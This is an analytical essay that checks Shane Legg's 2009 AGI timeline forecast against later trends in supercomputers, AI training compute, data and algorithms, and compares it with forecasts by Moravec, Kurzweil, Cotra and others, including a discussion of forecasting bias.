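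The record's growth then slowed from about 65% a year between 2009 and 2020 to about 31% a year since. China's LineShine took first place in June 2026 with 2.198 × 10^18 operations per second, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) reports the same score in November, on a list with fewer new machines than any before it. A machine with Legg's 10^20 would be about 45 times as fast. To reach that by the end of 2029, the record would have to more than triple every year. At the pace of the past six years, it would take until about 2041.

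Companies that build computers for AI got there much sooner. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) collected data on about 500 such machines for *Trends in AI Supercomputers* and found that the speed of the leading ones grew 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and 2025. By March 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI had built Colossus, whose 200,000 chips could do 2 × 10^20 operations a second. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the machine's successor, Colossus 2, at the equivalent of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, or about 1.5 × 10^21 operations a second.

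These figures are not LINPACK scores, because LINPACK requires 64-bit numbers. Neural networks can learn with 16 bits or fewer, and chips handle shorter numbers much faster. Fugaku itself reached 2 × 10^18 in 2020 on a test that allows lower precision. The AI figures are also theoretical maximums. El Capitan, an American government machine, has 22% of Colossus's 16-bit speed and a LINPACK score just below LineShine's. If the ratio of LINPACK score to 16-bit speed were the same for Colossus, it would score roughly 10^19, or a little under. Legg will therefore probably miss his 2030 target on the measure he chose, but AI companies passed that speed almost five years early in the arithmetic they use.

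In 2009 Legg also concluded that computing power was "unlikely to be the issue anymore" and that the main question was whether anyone could find the right algorithms. Epoch AI has estimated how many operations it took to train well-known models, which allows a check of the claim about computing power. It puts the largest publicly known training run, Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. The table shows how long training each model would have taken at full efficiency on the fastest computer of 2009 and on a machine with the speed Legg forecast for 2030.

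| Model | Operations in training | On the fastest computer of 2009 | At 10^20 a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original transformer, 2017 | 7.4 × 10^18 | 70 minutes | under a second |
| GPT-2, 2019 | 1.9 × 10^21 | 12 days | 19 seconds |
| GPT-3, 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 5.6 years | 52 minutes |
| Grok 4, 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 9,000 years | 58 days |

Legg was right about GPT-2, which someone with the right design could have trained in 2009 on an existing machine, though less efficiently than the table assumes. He was wrong about GPT-3 and everything after it, because the algorithm that worked needed far more computing power than anyone had in 2009. His qualification that more computing power "allows any algorithms we find to be less efficient" has held up well. The speed he called "just plain nuts", 10^20 operations per second, also turned out to be about right. Large training runs typically reach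 about 40% of a machine's maximum speed, so a machine that fast would train Grok 4 in about five months.

### Who paid for the growth?

Faster chips account for only about a quarter of the growth in the largest AI training runs since 2018. Epoch AI divides that growth into three factors. Each year the chips became 1.41 times as fast, and developers used 1.69 times as many of them and ran them for 1.53 times as long. Together, these changes made the runs about 3.6 times as large every year. Because the factors multiply, the fair way to divide the growth is by logarithms, which attributes about 27% of it to faster chips, about 41% to more chips, and about 33% to longer runs.

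Faster chips also cost more, so the split between higher spending and better performance per dollar is slightly different. According to Epoch AI's November 2026 figures, the cost of training a leading language model has grown by a factor of 3.5 a year, and the performance per dollar of AI chips by a factor of 1.49. Multiplying these gives 5.2, close to the fivefold yearly growth that Epoch finds in training computation, although the chip figure covers only the years since 2023. By the same logarithmic method, higher spending accounts for about three quarters of the growth.

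The computation used in leading training runs has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020. If developers had kept their budgets at the 2020 level and chips had improved at Epoch's rate throughout, it would have grown about 11-fold in six years, and a 10,000-fold increase would have taken 23 years.

Legg's 2009 argument has a serious gap because it extended a hardware trend, while most of the growth in computing power came from companies that kept multiplying their budgets. He had imagined research groups borrowing time on the supercomputers of the day, but companies built their own. Pilz and colleagues found that the private sector's share of AI computing power rose from under 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025. They estimate that the hardware for Colossus cost $7 billion, compared with about $200 million for Summit, the leading machine of 2019.

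Legg's 2023 explanation does include investment, since better algorithms make computers worth more. In *The Teenies*, he also predicted that more groups would start AGI projects, particularly from 2015, and that they would become "increasingly mainstream, serious and well funded". One reader replied that this sounded more like a wish than a prediction. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others launched OpenAI in December 2015 with pledges of $1 billion. The prediction was one of Legg's best, although he did not suggest that such groups would spend most of their money on computers.

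### More data than a lifetime

The idea of a human lifetime's data is easiest to test with words. In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (2023), the psychologist Frank estimates that a literate 20-year-old has heard and read at most about 400 million words. Educating Silicon's *How much LLM training data is there in the limit* (2024) gives a lower estimate of 100 to 200 million. At Frank's upper rates, an adult who reads two or three books a week would take in about 25 million words a year, or about 2 billion by the age of 80.

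| Training text | Size | Lifetimes of 2 billion words |
|---|---|---|
| Google's n-gram model, 2007 | 2 trillion tokens | about 1,000 |
| GPT-1, 2018 | about 0.8 billion words | 0.4 |
| GPT-2, 2019 | about 7 billion words | 3.5 |
| GPT-3, 2020 | 500 billion tokens | 250 |
| Chinchilla, 2022 | 1.4 trillion tokens | 700 |

A token is a little shorter than a word, so the figures in the last column are slightly too high where the size is in tokens.

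Two years before Legg wrote his post, Google had built a language model from more words than a person encounters in a lifetime. This n-gram model, which Educating Silicon reports was in use until at least 2013, counted how often each short run of words occurred and used the counts to predict the next word. The model helped Google Translate, but a table of counts cannot connect ideas across a page, however much text goes into it, so the data alone achieved very little. This is consistent with Legg's argument, which also required algorithms that keep improving with more data.

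The GPT models passed a lifetime's words between 2018 and 2019, very close to the decade Legg named, but nothing special happened at that point. GPT-3, which changed many researchers' minds, learned from hundreds of lifetimes of text. Frank notes that language models trained on only as much text as a person gets are at best like an incoherent autocomplete, and cannot pick up a new task from examples as a child can. He suggests that people may learn from less because evolution has prepared their brains, they can see and touch what words refer to, and other people talk with them. A human lifetime turned out to be a poor guide to how much text a machine would need. If Legg had known that it would need several hundred lifetimes, the same reasoning might well have given him a later date.

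However, Legg spoke of what a person experiences, so he may have meant the senses as well as words. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, compared the data a child takes in through the eyes with the text used to train a language model. He estimated that the optic nerves carry about 20 million bytes a second, so a four-year-old who has been awake for 16,000 hours has received about 10^15 bytes through the eyes, while a large language model learned from about 2 × 10^13 bytes of text.

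At LeCun's rate, 80 years of waking life come to about 3.4 × 10^16 bytes, or 1,700 times as much as the model's text. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* gives LeCun's figure for all the text on the internet as about 10^14 bytes, so more text could not close that gap.

But nobody knows how much sensory data a person takes in over a lifetime, even to within a factor of ten. *Data and tokens a 30 year old human trains on*, a LessWrong post, estimates that about 153 million billion bytes reach the receptors in the eye in 30 years. A reader objected that the nerves pass on only about a thousandth of that. With this correction, an 80-year life comes to about 4 × 10^14 bytes, some 80 times less than LeCun's rate gives. Bytes are also a poor measure of how much there is to learn, since most of what the eyes send repeats what they sent a moment before.

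The comparison is simpler for video, which can be counted in hours. An 80-year life has about 467,000 waking hours, and V-JEPA 2, a model that LeCun's group at Meta released in June 2025, learned from more than a million hours of internet video. By that count, Legg's premise also came true for sight, in the middle of the decade he named. Video has mattered much less than text so far, because the systems that now look closest to AGI got most of their knowledge from text.

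Legg was right that growing quantities of data would make general learning methods succeed, and what followed depended on this. The lifetime threshold, the part of his argument that pointed to the 2020s, did not work as he described.

### Did anything "fill the role of cortex" by 2020?

Legg's 2009 post was more specific about algorithms. He guessed that within ten years machine learning would supply a substitute for the cortex, in the form of "sufficiently powerful hierarchical temporal generative models". A generative model learns to produce data like the data it was trained on. "Temporal" means that it handles sequences, and "hierarchical" means that it builds abstract features out of simpler ones.

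He named four approaches that might lead there. A deep belief network learns one layer at a time, with each layer modelling the patterns in the layer below. Temporal graphical models represent how uncertain quantities affect one another over time. Liquid computation feeds a signal into a fixed, tangled network and trains only the part that reads the network's output. Slow feature analysis looks for slowly changing properties, such as which object is in view, in quickly changing signals, such as the brightness of each pixel.

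The transformer appeared in June 2017 and GPT-2 in February 2019, both before the deadline at the end of 2019. A transformer that predicts text fits Legg's description well. It is generative, it models sequences, and its later layers tend to represent more abstract properties than its early ones. Its designers were machine learning researchers working on translation, who did not need a theory of the cortex. GPT-2 could write several coherent paragraphs and answer some questions without being trained for that task. Such models also play the part Legg gave the cortex. His design had a cortex that models the world and a separate system that learns from rewards, and developers now train a large predictive model and then apply reinforcement learning to it. Talking to Patel in 2023, Legg compared the weights of such models to the synapses of the cortex.

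However, none of the four approaches Legg named produced the transformer. Deep belief networks helped revive interest in deep learning, but researchers had largely abandoned them by the middle of the decade. GPT-2 was far from doing what the cortex does, which includes seeing, hearing and planning movements. It handled only text, contradicted itself after a page or so, and translated poorly. Calling it "sufficiently powerful" relies on what larger versions did later. Legg's comments also suggest a later date, since he said in 2023 that researchers had only recently learned to build models with some degree of understanding.

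On the fairest reading, Legg predicted the right kind of component from the right field, and the design existed by his deadline but a strong enough version did not. GPT-3 came five months after the deadline and handled only text. GPT-4, which could also interpret images, came more than three years after it. This is impressive for a guess that named the field, the type of model and a decade, and it is the most accurate statement about algorithms in his early forecasts. It also worked against the founders' plan, because it meant that AGI's most important part could be built without any new discovery about the brain.

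### The proto-AGI

In 2011, Legg forecast a "proto-AGI" by the end of 2019. He wanted it to combine basic vision, hearing, movement and language. By the end of 2019, separate systems had each of these abilities. Neural networks could recognise objects and transcribe speech, GPT-2 could write, and a robot hand at OpenAI had learned to turn the faces of a Rubik's cube. But nobody had combined the abilities in one system. DeepMind's Gato, the nearest attempt, came more than two years after the deadline and could not process audio.

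DeepMind had enough computing power to train a system like Gato by Legg's deadline, so a lack of it does not explain the delay. Epoch AI estimates that Gato took 4 × 10^21 operations to train, about twice as many as GPT-2. AlphaStar, the program DeepMind had trained to play the strategy game *StarCraft II* by October 2019, took 27 times as many as Gato. This comparison slightly understates the computing Gato required, because Gato learned from recordings of other agents that DeepMind had to train first. But at the time of the deadline, DeepMind had not yet decided to treat words, images and movements as one kind of sequence for a transformer to predict, and few people anywhere were trying to build such a system.

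Google's Gemini models handled text, images and sound from December 2023, and Google DeepMind adapted them to control robots in March 2025. That was probably the first time a single family of models covered Legg's whole list, about five years after his deadline. Legg regarded the proto-AGI as a step towards AGI, so its absence at the end of 2019 was a good reason to expect AGI later than 2028.

### Graphics cards, faces and translation

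Legg's worst prediction in *The Teenies* was about the hardware that later made AI possible. He wrote that the market for graphics cards, which draw the images in video games, would collapse during the 2010s because the cards would become better than consumers needed. He thought ordinary processors might then take over their work.

Readers objected immediately, and on 15 January he softened the prediction. He reasoned that three-dimensional displays would double the demand for graphics power, sharper screens could multiply it by five, and better image quality could multiply it by another ten. This increase of about a hundredfold might keep the market going to the end of the decade. He now thought that a collapse, if it came, would probably happen because a company such as Intel had built good graphics into its main chips.

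A paper he had mentioned in December undermines this prediction. In it, graphics cards trained deep belief networks about 100 times as fast as ordinary processors. If neural networks became as important as he believed, the makers of these cards would gain an enormous number of new customers. Yet when he estimated demand a few weeks later, he counted only people looking at screens, and so did the readers who argued with him. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *China's LineShine Tops TOP500, Becomes World's Fastest Supercomputer* reports that Nvidia, which began as a maker of graphics cards, now supplies technology for 81% of the machines on the TOP500 list.

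The error shows how little he foresaw of how computing for AI would grow. Gamers paid for the early development of the chips, and AI companies later bought hundreds of thousands of them. If the market had collapsed as he predicted, neural network researchers would have lost their cheapest source of computing just as they began to need it.

His Halloween assumption about desktops was also too optimistic. Two of the best graphics cards of 2009 could together do about 10^13 operations a second in 32-bit arithmetic, and he expected desktops that could do 10^15 to be widely available by the early 2020s. Two of Nvidia's fastest consumer cards of 2022 could together do about 1.7 × 10^14, roughly a sixth of what he expected, though the gap is smaller at lower precision.

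In the comments under *The Teenies*, a reader called Roberto suggested that machine translation and face recognition would have a strong impact in the coming decade. Legg replied that computers already did both quite well, but that removing the last few percent of errors would take a major breakthrough. Near-perfect translation would require a computer to understand the world, so it might have to wait for "something quite close to AGI". Until then, he expected trained people to be cheaper and more accurate for most tasks, and the technology to be useful only where errors did not matter much.

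For faces, this was wrong. In tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, programs failed to find the matching photograph in about 5% of searches in 2010, and the best programs of 2018 failed in 0.2%. These programs had no information about the world except faces. Police forces and border agencies adopted them, although errors matter a great deal in that work.

Translation is harder to judge. In 2016 Google replaced its old system with a neural network that could only translate, and which made far fewer errors. By then people were using Google Translate for more than 100 billion words a day, so Legg was wrong to suppose that translation would have little use without a more general system. His deeper point has held up better, because some sentences can be translated correctly only by someone who knows what they describe, and the best automatic translators today are general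 language models, which are also the systems closest to AGI.

### Was neuroscience one of the reasons that held?

AGI in the late 2020s still looks plausible because computing power and data kept growing, and because machine learning researchers found a general method that improves with both. Legg's 2009 post included the growth in computing power and the general method in its argument. He wrote about the growth in data a few weeks later but didn't connect it to the date. Both times, he left out the extra spending that made computing power grow so fast.

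Legg's date did not depend on neuroscience and cannot have come from it. He had been predicting 2025 for a decade, and he kept it as the most likely year in 2009, when he learned far more neuroscience than ever before. Two months after the post, he gave a seminar on the brain's architecture. The abstract published by the Oxford Martin School describes neuroscience as a source of "useful design insights" and does not mention dates.

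Neuroscience probably made him more confident, since he appealed to it when Carl Shulman challenged the width of his forecast. This was a weak use of it, because the brain was evidence that a design worked, but not of how long engineers would take to build one.

He relied most on the brain's reinforcement learning system, which he expected scientists to understand well by 2020. Reinforcement learning did become important, as the reasoning models showed, but not in the form that the dopamine evidence supported, which was temporal-difference learning. That form relies on a running prediction of future reward, and DeepSeek's method for R1 has none. The reinforcement learning behind ChatGPT did include a related kind of prediction, so the brain's version was useful for a time, but DeepSeek's results show that a language model can learn to reason without such a prediction.

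Understanding of the dopamine system did improve during the decade, partly thanks to AI. In January 2020, Will Dabney and colleagues at DeepMind and Harvard reported in *Nature* that individual dopamine neurons in mice differ in how optimistic their predictions are, so that together they represent a range of possible rewards instead of a single average. The researchers looked for this because an algorithm DeepMind had developed for Atari games already represented rewards as a range.

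## Could the dates have held by luck?

A forecaster is lucky if a date looks right but the events that made it right were not the ones the forecaster relied on. AGI has not arrived yet. If it arrives around 2030, as Hassabis and many others expect, the date Legg gave in 2009 would be roughly right, but it would still be unclear how much credit he deserved.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, propose testing a prediction by imagining that something the forecaster's argument leaves out had gone differently, then asking whether the prediction would still have held. They think Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, does well on this test because it seems to need little more than a market economy and no major catastrophe.

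Legg's 2009 argument does badly because it left out the growth in companies' budgets. If budgets had stayed frozen, the computing behind today's models would still be many years away. But he did rely on faster computers and a general learning method, and both arrived. Other forecasters shared only some of his premises, so their records help show which premises mattered.

### Counting the brain's operations

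In the early 1970s, the roboticist Hans Moravec was trying to make a computer see in stereo at Stanford. His adviser, John McCarthy, believed that existing computers were fast enough for human-level AI and that the field lacked only theory, about "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins" of it. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls concluding that the machine was far too slow even for vision. He estimated that the brain does about 10^12 operations a second. In 1974 he thought that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could match that speed in about ten years by linking a million chips. By the end of the decade nobody had offered such a budget, and he expected matching the brain to take about 20 years with an effort like that put into weapons laboratories.

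In the 1980s Moravec found a better way to estimate the computing speed needed to match the brain. The retina detects edges and motion, and programs that do the same job need about 10^9 operations a second. Scaling that up by the number of neurons gave 10^13 for the whole brain. In the 1990s he scaled by volume instead, and because the brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, he got 10^14 (Moravec 1998, *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*). He expected a $1,000 personal computer to reach that speed by about 2030.

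The dates Moravec gave in his 1988 book *Mind Children* are in dispute. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, has an imaginary Moravec predict strong AI for about 2010. In the book, however, Moravec expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach the brain's speed in 2010 and a $1,000 machine to reach it by 2030. In the heading for that part of the book, he promised human equivalence in 40 years, which makes 2028 the fairer date to hold him to.

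Moravec's hardware forecast was excellent. In January 2025 Nvidia began selling a graphics card that does about 10^14 operations a second for $1,999, or roughly $1,000 in 1998 money. (These are the simple parallel sums that graphics cards do best, so the comparison is a little generous.) But the card would need about 150,000 years to train Grok 4, the largest model in the previous section's comparison. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) mainly claims that AI improves as researchers get faster machines, and this was right. But Moravec based his date on the computing power needed to run a mind, while the speed of progress has depended mostly on the far larger amount needed to train one.

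Ray Kurzweil's date has a similar weakness. Armstrong and Sotala quote his prediction that by 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test, in which judges question it by text and try to tell it from a person. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* he estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10^16 operations a second, 200 times Moravec's figure, and expected $1,000 to buy that much computing by about 2020. Graphics cards in 2020 were more than 100 times too slow. He also expected scientists to get much of the software by scanning the brain and copying its methods, which has not happened.

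Even so, Kurzweil's date may turn out to be late. In 2025 researchers at the University of California, San Diego found that judges took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of five-minute tests. That result does not settle his 2029 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, because the bet's rules require two-hour interviews.

The predicted dates depend heavily on guesses about the brain's computing power. Moravec's first figure and Kurzweil's differ by a factor of 20,000. Moravec had found that the cost of transistors fell a hundredfold each decade, and at that rate closing the gap would take more than 21 years. Kurzweil still arrived at a date close to Moravec's because he assumed that growth in computing power would speed up.

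### A more careful calculation

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published a far more detailed forecast in 2020. She estimated how much computation it would take to train a system comparable to the brain, and separately projected spending, chip prices and the efficiency of algorithms. She was forecasting transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a blog review of her report, lists her results as a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052, and almost 80% by 2100. Even under her most aggressive assumptions, the median date was 2040, according to *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*.

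Cotra had eleven more years of evidence than Legg had in 2009, and she included the spending he left out. Yet her date now looks about 20 years too late. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) traces most of the error to her estimate that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year. The actual gain was about 200%. She took her estimate mainly from a study of image recognition and warned readers that she had spent the least time on this part of the model.

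Effective computation, which combines the amount of computing with the efficiency of the algorithms, therefore grew about 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold that Cotra and a later modeller, Tom Davidson, had expected. If AGI needs a trillion times as much effective computation as the best model of 2020, closing that gap takes about 22 years at 3.6-fold a year, until 2042, and about 12 years at 10.7-fold, until 2032. The full models give similar answers. Davidson's median was 2043, and when John Crox put the observed growth rates into Davidson's model, the estimate moved to 2030.

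A compute-based model with accurate inputs gives a date of about 2030, so the founders' general approach was sound. But nobody had those inputs in 2009. Legg had not estimated how fast algorithms would improve or how much companies would spend, and a reasonable guess about either could have moved his date by a decade or more. In 2022, Cotra moved her own median to about 2040.

Yudkowsky's case makes it harder to credit the method. He argued that forecasts based on the brain's computing power never work, but he expected AI sooner than Cotra did and once offered even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously. He reasoned that if existing methods were going to take until the 2050s, researchers would probably invent something faster first. Existing methods turned out to be fast enough, so his date was better than his explanation of how AI would arrive.

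### Betting on the brain

In July 2009, five months before Legg's post, the neuroscientist Henry Markram told a TED audience in Oxford that scientists could build a detailed simulation of a human brain in ten years. The European Union chose his Human Brain Project in 2013 as a ten-year flagship with a planned budget of about €1 billion. Hundreds of neuroscientists signed a letter of protest the following year, partly because they thought such a simulation was premature, and Markram lost control of the project in 2015. That year his Swiss group published a simulation of about 31,000 neurons from a rat's cortex, compared with the 86 billion neurons in a human brain. The European project produced useful atlases and software but had not simulated a human brain when it ended in 2023.

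Markram's failure counts against copying the brain's circuits, an approach Hassabis had rejected in 2010. Jeff Hawkins, who invented the PalmPilot, is a closer comparison because he also wanted to copy the brain's algorithm rather than its cells. In *On Intelligence* (2004), he argued that the whole cortex runs one general procedure that stores sequences and predicts what comes next. The next year he founded Numenta to turn this theory into software.

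Hawkins was right to make prediction central, and his theory resembles the "hierarchical temporal" models that Legg hoped for in 2009. Legg recommended Hawkins's book to beginners in the comments on *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, though he found nothing very original in it. But Numenta tied the idea to the details of how cortical cells work, and its software was used mainly to spot unusual events in streams of data. OpenAI took a less biological version of the same idea and scaled it up enormously.

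| Forecaster | Year | Relied mainly on | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 1974 | computing power and an Apollo-scale budget | about 1984 |
| Moravec | 1988 | computing power | about 2028 |
| Kurzweil | about 1999 | computing power and brain scans | 2029, for the Turing test |
| Markram | 2009 | copying the brain's circuits | about 2019, for a simulated brain |
| Legg | 2009 | computing power, better algorithms and the brain's design | mode 2025, mean 2028 |
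| Cotra | 2020 | computing power, spending and better algorithms | 2052, for transformative AI |

The better dates came from forecasts based on computing power. This makes sense because engineers have measured its growth for decades, so a forecaster can extend the curve, and neuroscience has no comparable curve. But the comparison covers only a handful of people, who were predicting different things. Moravec's first date and Cotra's were also based on computing power, and they held up less well.

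The curve leaves out insight, which Armstrong and Sotala say hardly anyone can forecast. They distinguish it from "grind", steady work that people can forecast fairly well. An argument from faster computers to AI is valid only if the remaining work is grind. McCarthy thought AI needed insight, and in 1977 he would say only that it might take five to 500 years. Legg's answer, as he gave it in 2023, was that growing computing power and data would give people an incentive to look for better algorithms until they found them. The transformer supports this argument, but the argument does not explain why the search should succeed in one decade rather than the next.

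### Shulman's objection

Carl Shulman complained that Legg was too confident in his 90% range, which a forecaster can be even with sound premises. Legg had discounted Josh Tenenbaum's disagreement because he doubted that cognitive science would help to build AGI. When Shulman asked why, Legg said he hadn't had much exposure to the field and that the work he had seen seemed "shaky and speculative".

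Legg may have been right about cognitive science, which contributed little to language models. But Shulman's point was about how much weight to give other people's judgement. Suppose Legg's own reasoning put 95% on the years 2018 to 2036, and equally capable experts who disagreed put 20% on them. Giving both views equal weight would have led him to about 58%. To reach the 90% he stated, he would have had to give his own view 93% of the weight, and nothing in his reply justifies that.

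In another comment, Tim Tyler wrote that his own estimate, from October 2008, agreed with Legg's to the year. The two estimates may not have been independent, since people who post forecasts on a blog about AGI are likely to have read the same books. Legg also said that most AGI researchers he knew had almost no presence online and kept the term out of their papers, for fear of looking like cranks. Neither he nor Shulman could therefore tell what the whole group believed.

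If AGI arrives before 2037, Shulman will still have been right to object. Someone who had given the window 58% would also have expected AGI by then, so its arrival would favour Legg's 90% by only about 1.6 to one. Recent forecasters with much more evidence use far wider ranges. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), by a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, one contributor gave a 10% chance that coding would be fully automated by mid-2027 and a 90% chance by 2085, and this is a narrower goal than AGI. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved its dates only slightly earlier.

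### Whose forecasts get recorded?

Optimists are more likely to go into AI, and more likely still to work on AGI. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* reports that the median AGI researcher in a collection of published forecasts expected human-level AI about two decades earlier than the median researcher elsewhere in AI. Perhaps AGI researchers knew more, or perhaps the field attracted people who already expected human-level AI soon. Its arrival around 2030 would not settle which, because a group selected for optimism would also look right if human-level AI came early.

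Early dates are also more likely to reach print. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives the example of ten authors who write books about 2050, each expecting AI in a different decade of the century. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, and the others may have no reason to. An early version of the collection showed the same bias when it recorded Kurzweil's bet with Kapor as a prediction by Kurzweil but not by Kapor. AI Impacts estimates that such effects move the median of published statements by less than a decade.

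The collection comes from Armstrong and Sotala's study. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, a small AI safety organisation, had gathered 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, and 95 of these gave a date for human-level AI. Experts' dates were often 50 years apart. About a third of the predictions Armstrong and Sotala counted as expert put human-level AI 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made, and non-experts' predictions followed almost the same pattern.

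That comparison was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column of their spreadsheet. The column recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority, not whether the person making it was an expert. Kurzweil and Moravec were in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong re-sorted the predictions.

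| Group | Predicted AI 10–25 years ahead | Predicted AI more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups are small, and the 54% is probably seven predictions out of thirteen. Armstrong and Sotala also found that failed past predictions looked much like the rest. This finding is weaker than it sounds, because a prediction could have failed by 2012 only if its date had passed, which excludes most long-range predictions. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* makes the related criticism that comparing failed predictions with all predictions differs from comparing old ones with new ones.

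Legg's forecast is typical of his group. In 2009 the mode of his forecast was 16 years away and the mean was 19, and the founders' "20-year project" is in the same range. But people who always say "about 20 years" have to keep moving the date, and Legg had been naming 2025 since about 1999. That habit might explain why he first chose 2025, but not why he kept it.

These forecasts are also not independent. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied 65 of them for Open Philanthropy, found that about 70% came from three sources: the first AI scientists, a close group of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and one series of interviews from 2011 and 2012. Legg was one of the interviewees. He has also said that he formed his view after reading Kurzweil, so if both men's dates hold, that is closer to one success than two. The AI Futures Project judges that Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg have a "surprisingly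 good track record", but it chose them in 2025, when their dates already looked good.

Older forecasts show how easily someone can turn out to be right by chance. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would be taking over science by 1978, and by 1970 he had moved a similar forecast to about 1994. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years. If AGI arrives in 2030, the largest group will have been right, but its answer covered every year after 2022.

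### What can one hit prove?

A rough calculation limits how strongly the founders' success could point to skill. Suppose forecasters with no skill scatter their dates evenly over 50 years, and a hit is a date in a given six-year window, such as 2025 to 2030. Six years is 12% of 50, so about one unskilled forecaster in eight will hit. A perfect forecaster always hits, so a single hit is at most about eight times as likely from a skilled forecaster as from an unskilled one.

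How convincing that is depends on how common skill is. If one forecaster in 20 is skilled, the odds of skill before the hit are 1 to 19. A hit multiplies those odds by eight and a third, so the chance that the forecaster was skilled rises to 30%.

Legg's case is weaker than this upper limit because he spread his probability over many years. On his log-normal curve from 2010, AGI had about a 37% chance of arriving from 2025 to 2030. A forecast spread evenly over 50 years would have given those years 12%, so AGI's arrival then would favour Legg's forecast over the even one by about three to one.

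The evidence is even weaker if people choose the forecaster after seeing who was right. An unskilled forecaster has a 12% chance of a hit, so the chance of at least one hit among ten is 1 − 0.88^10, or 72%. AGI researchers' dates also cluster, with 54% in a 15-year band. A six-year window inside that band would catch about one in five of their dates, which raises the chance of at least one hit among ten to about 89%.

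These figures assume the forecasters worked independently. If all ten had copied one book, they would hit or miss together, and the chance of at least one hit would drop back to 12% under the even scatter. Ten hits would then be no stronger evidence than one. The real forecasters were somewhere between full independence and copying.

Interviewers picked Legg partly because he co-founded a famous laboratory, not only because of his date. He also published the forecast before the laboratory existed. But one date is weak evidence whether or not it proves right. His shorter-range predictions, which had mixed results, are better evidence because there are several of them and each could fail independently.

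### Did DeepMind help its own date come true?

Another possible explanation, besides luck and foresight, is that the founders were in a position to make AGI come sooner. The clearest example is Legg's prediction that more groups would start serious AGI projects, since he started one of the first himself within months of predicting it.

DeepMind's rivals reacted to it. In May 2015, a year after Google bought the laboratory, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that if somebody was going to develop AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email became public in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. They launched OpenAI that December. Three months later AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, and the investor Kai-Fu Lee has called its victories a "Sputnik moment" for China, whose government published a national AI plan in 2017. OpenAI later built GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and ChatGPT pushed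 Google to compete, which led to Gemini. Without DeepMind, this chain of events might have started later.

DeepMind's hiring probably had mixed effects on progress in the field. By 2016 the laboratory had about 400 employees, who cost $138 million that year, or about $345,000 each. Pay like that attracted people to the field and pushed rivals to offer more. But DeepMind put many of its best researchers to work on games, and some of them might otherwise have worked on language models sooner. OpenAI also spent much of its early effort on games and robots, so DeepMind's example may have delayed the language models that later overtook its own approach.

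In 2023 Patel asked Legg where AI would be without DeepMind. Legg found it very hard to reason about what would have happened, but he thought the laboratory had accelerated progress, "maybe" by a bit. He said AlphaGo had changed some people's minds and DeepMind could take on larger projects than most university groups. But he pointed out that DeepMind had not created ImageNet, the collection of labelled images behind the 2012 contest that drew a lot of investment into neural networks. He thought much of the progress would have happened before long anyway, because researchers about to publish an idea often find that somebody else has nearly the same one.

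Legg has some reason to play down DeepMind's effect, since people who worry about AI blame the laboratory for speeding it up, and Patel's question was partly about that. But the history mostly supports Legg. The transformer, the GPT models and the first scaling laws for language models all came from outside DeepMind, and researchers at Google Brain were already working on neural networks for language before AlphaGo played Lee.

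How far DeepMind moved the date depends on whether it only made training runs larger or caused the growth in spending on them. The computation in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. If DeepMind's influence made every run 25 times larger, but growth would have been equally fast without it, AGI would come only about two years sooner. That could move a date into or out of a six-year window, but it would not explain why Legg was in the right decade. If DeepMind caused the growth in spending, by provoking a race that nobody else would have started, the effect could be a decade or more. This is harder to believe, because Google, Microsoft and Facebook were all investing in deep learning before AlphaGo, and a language model as useful as ChatGPT would have attracted money whoever built it first.
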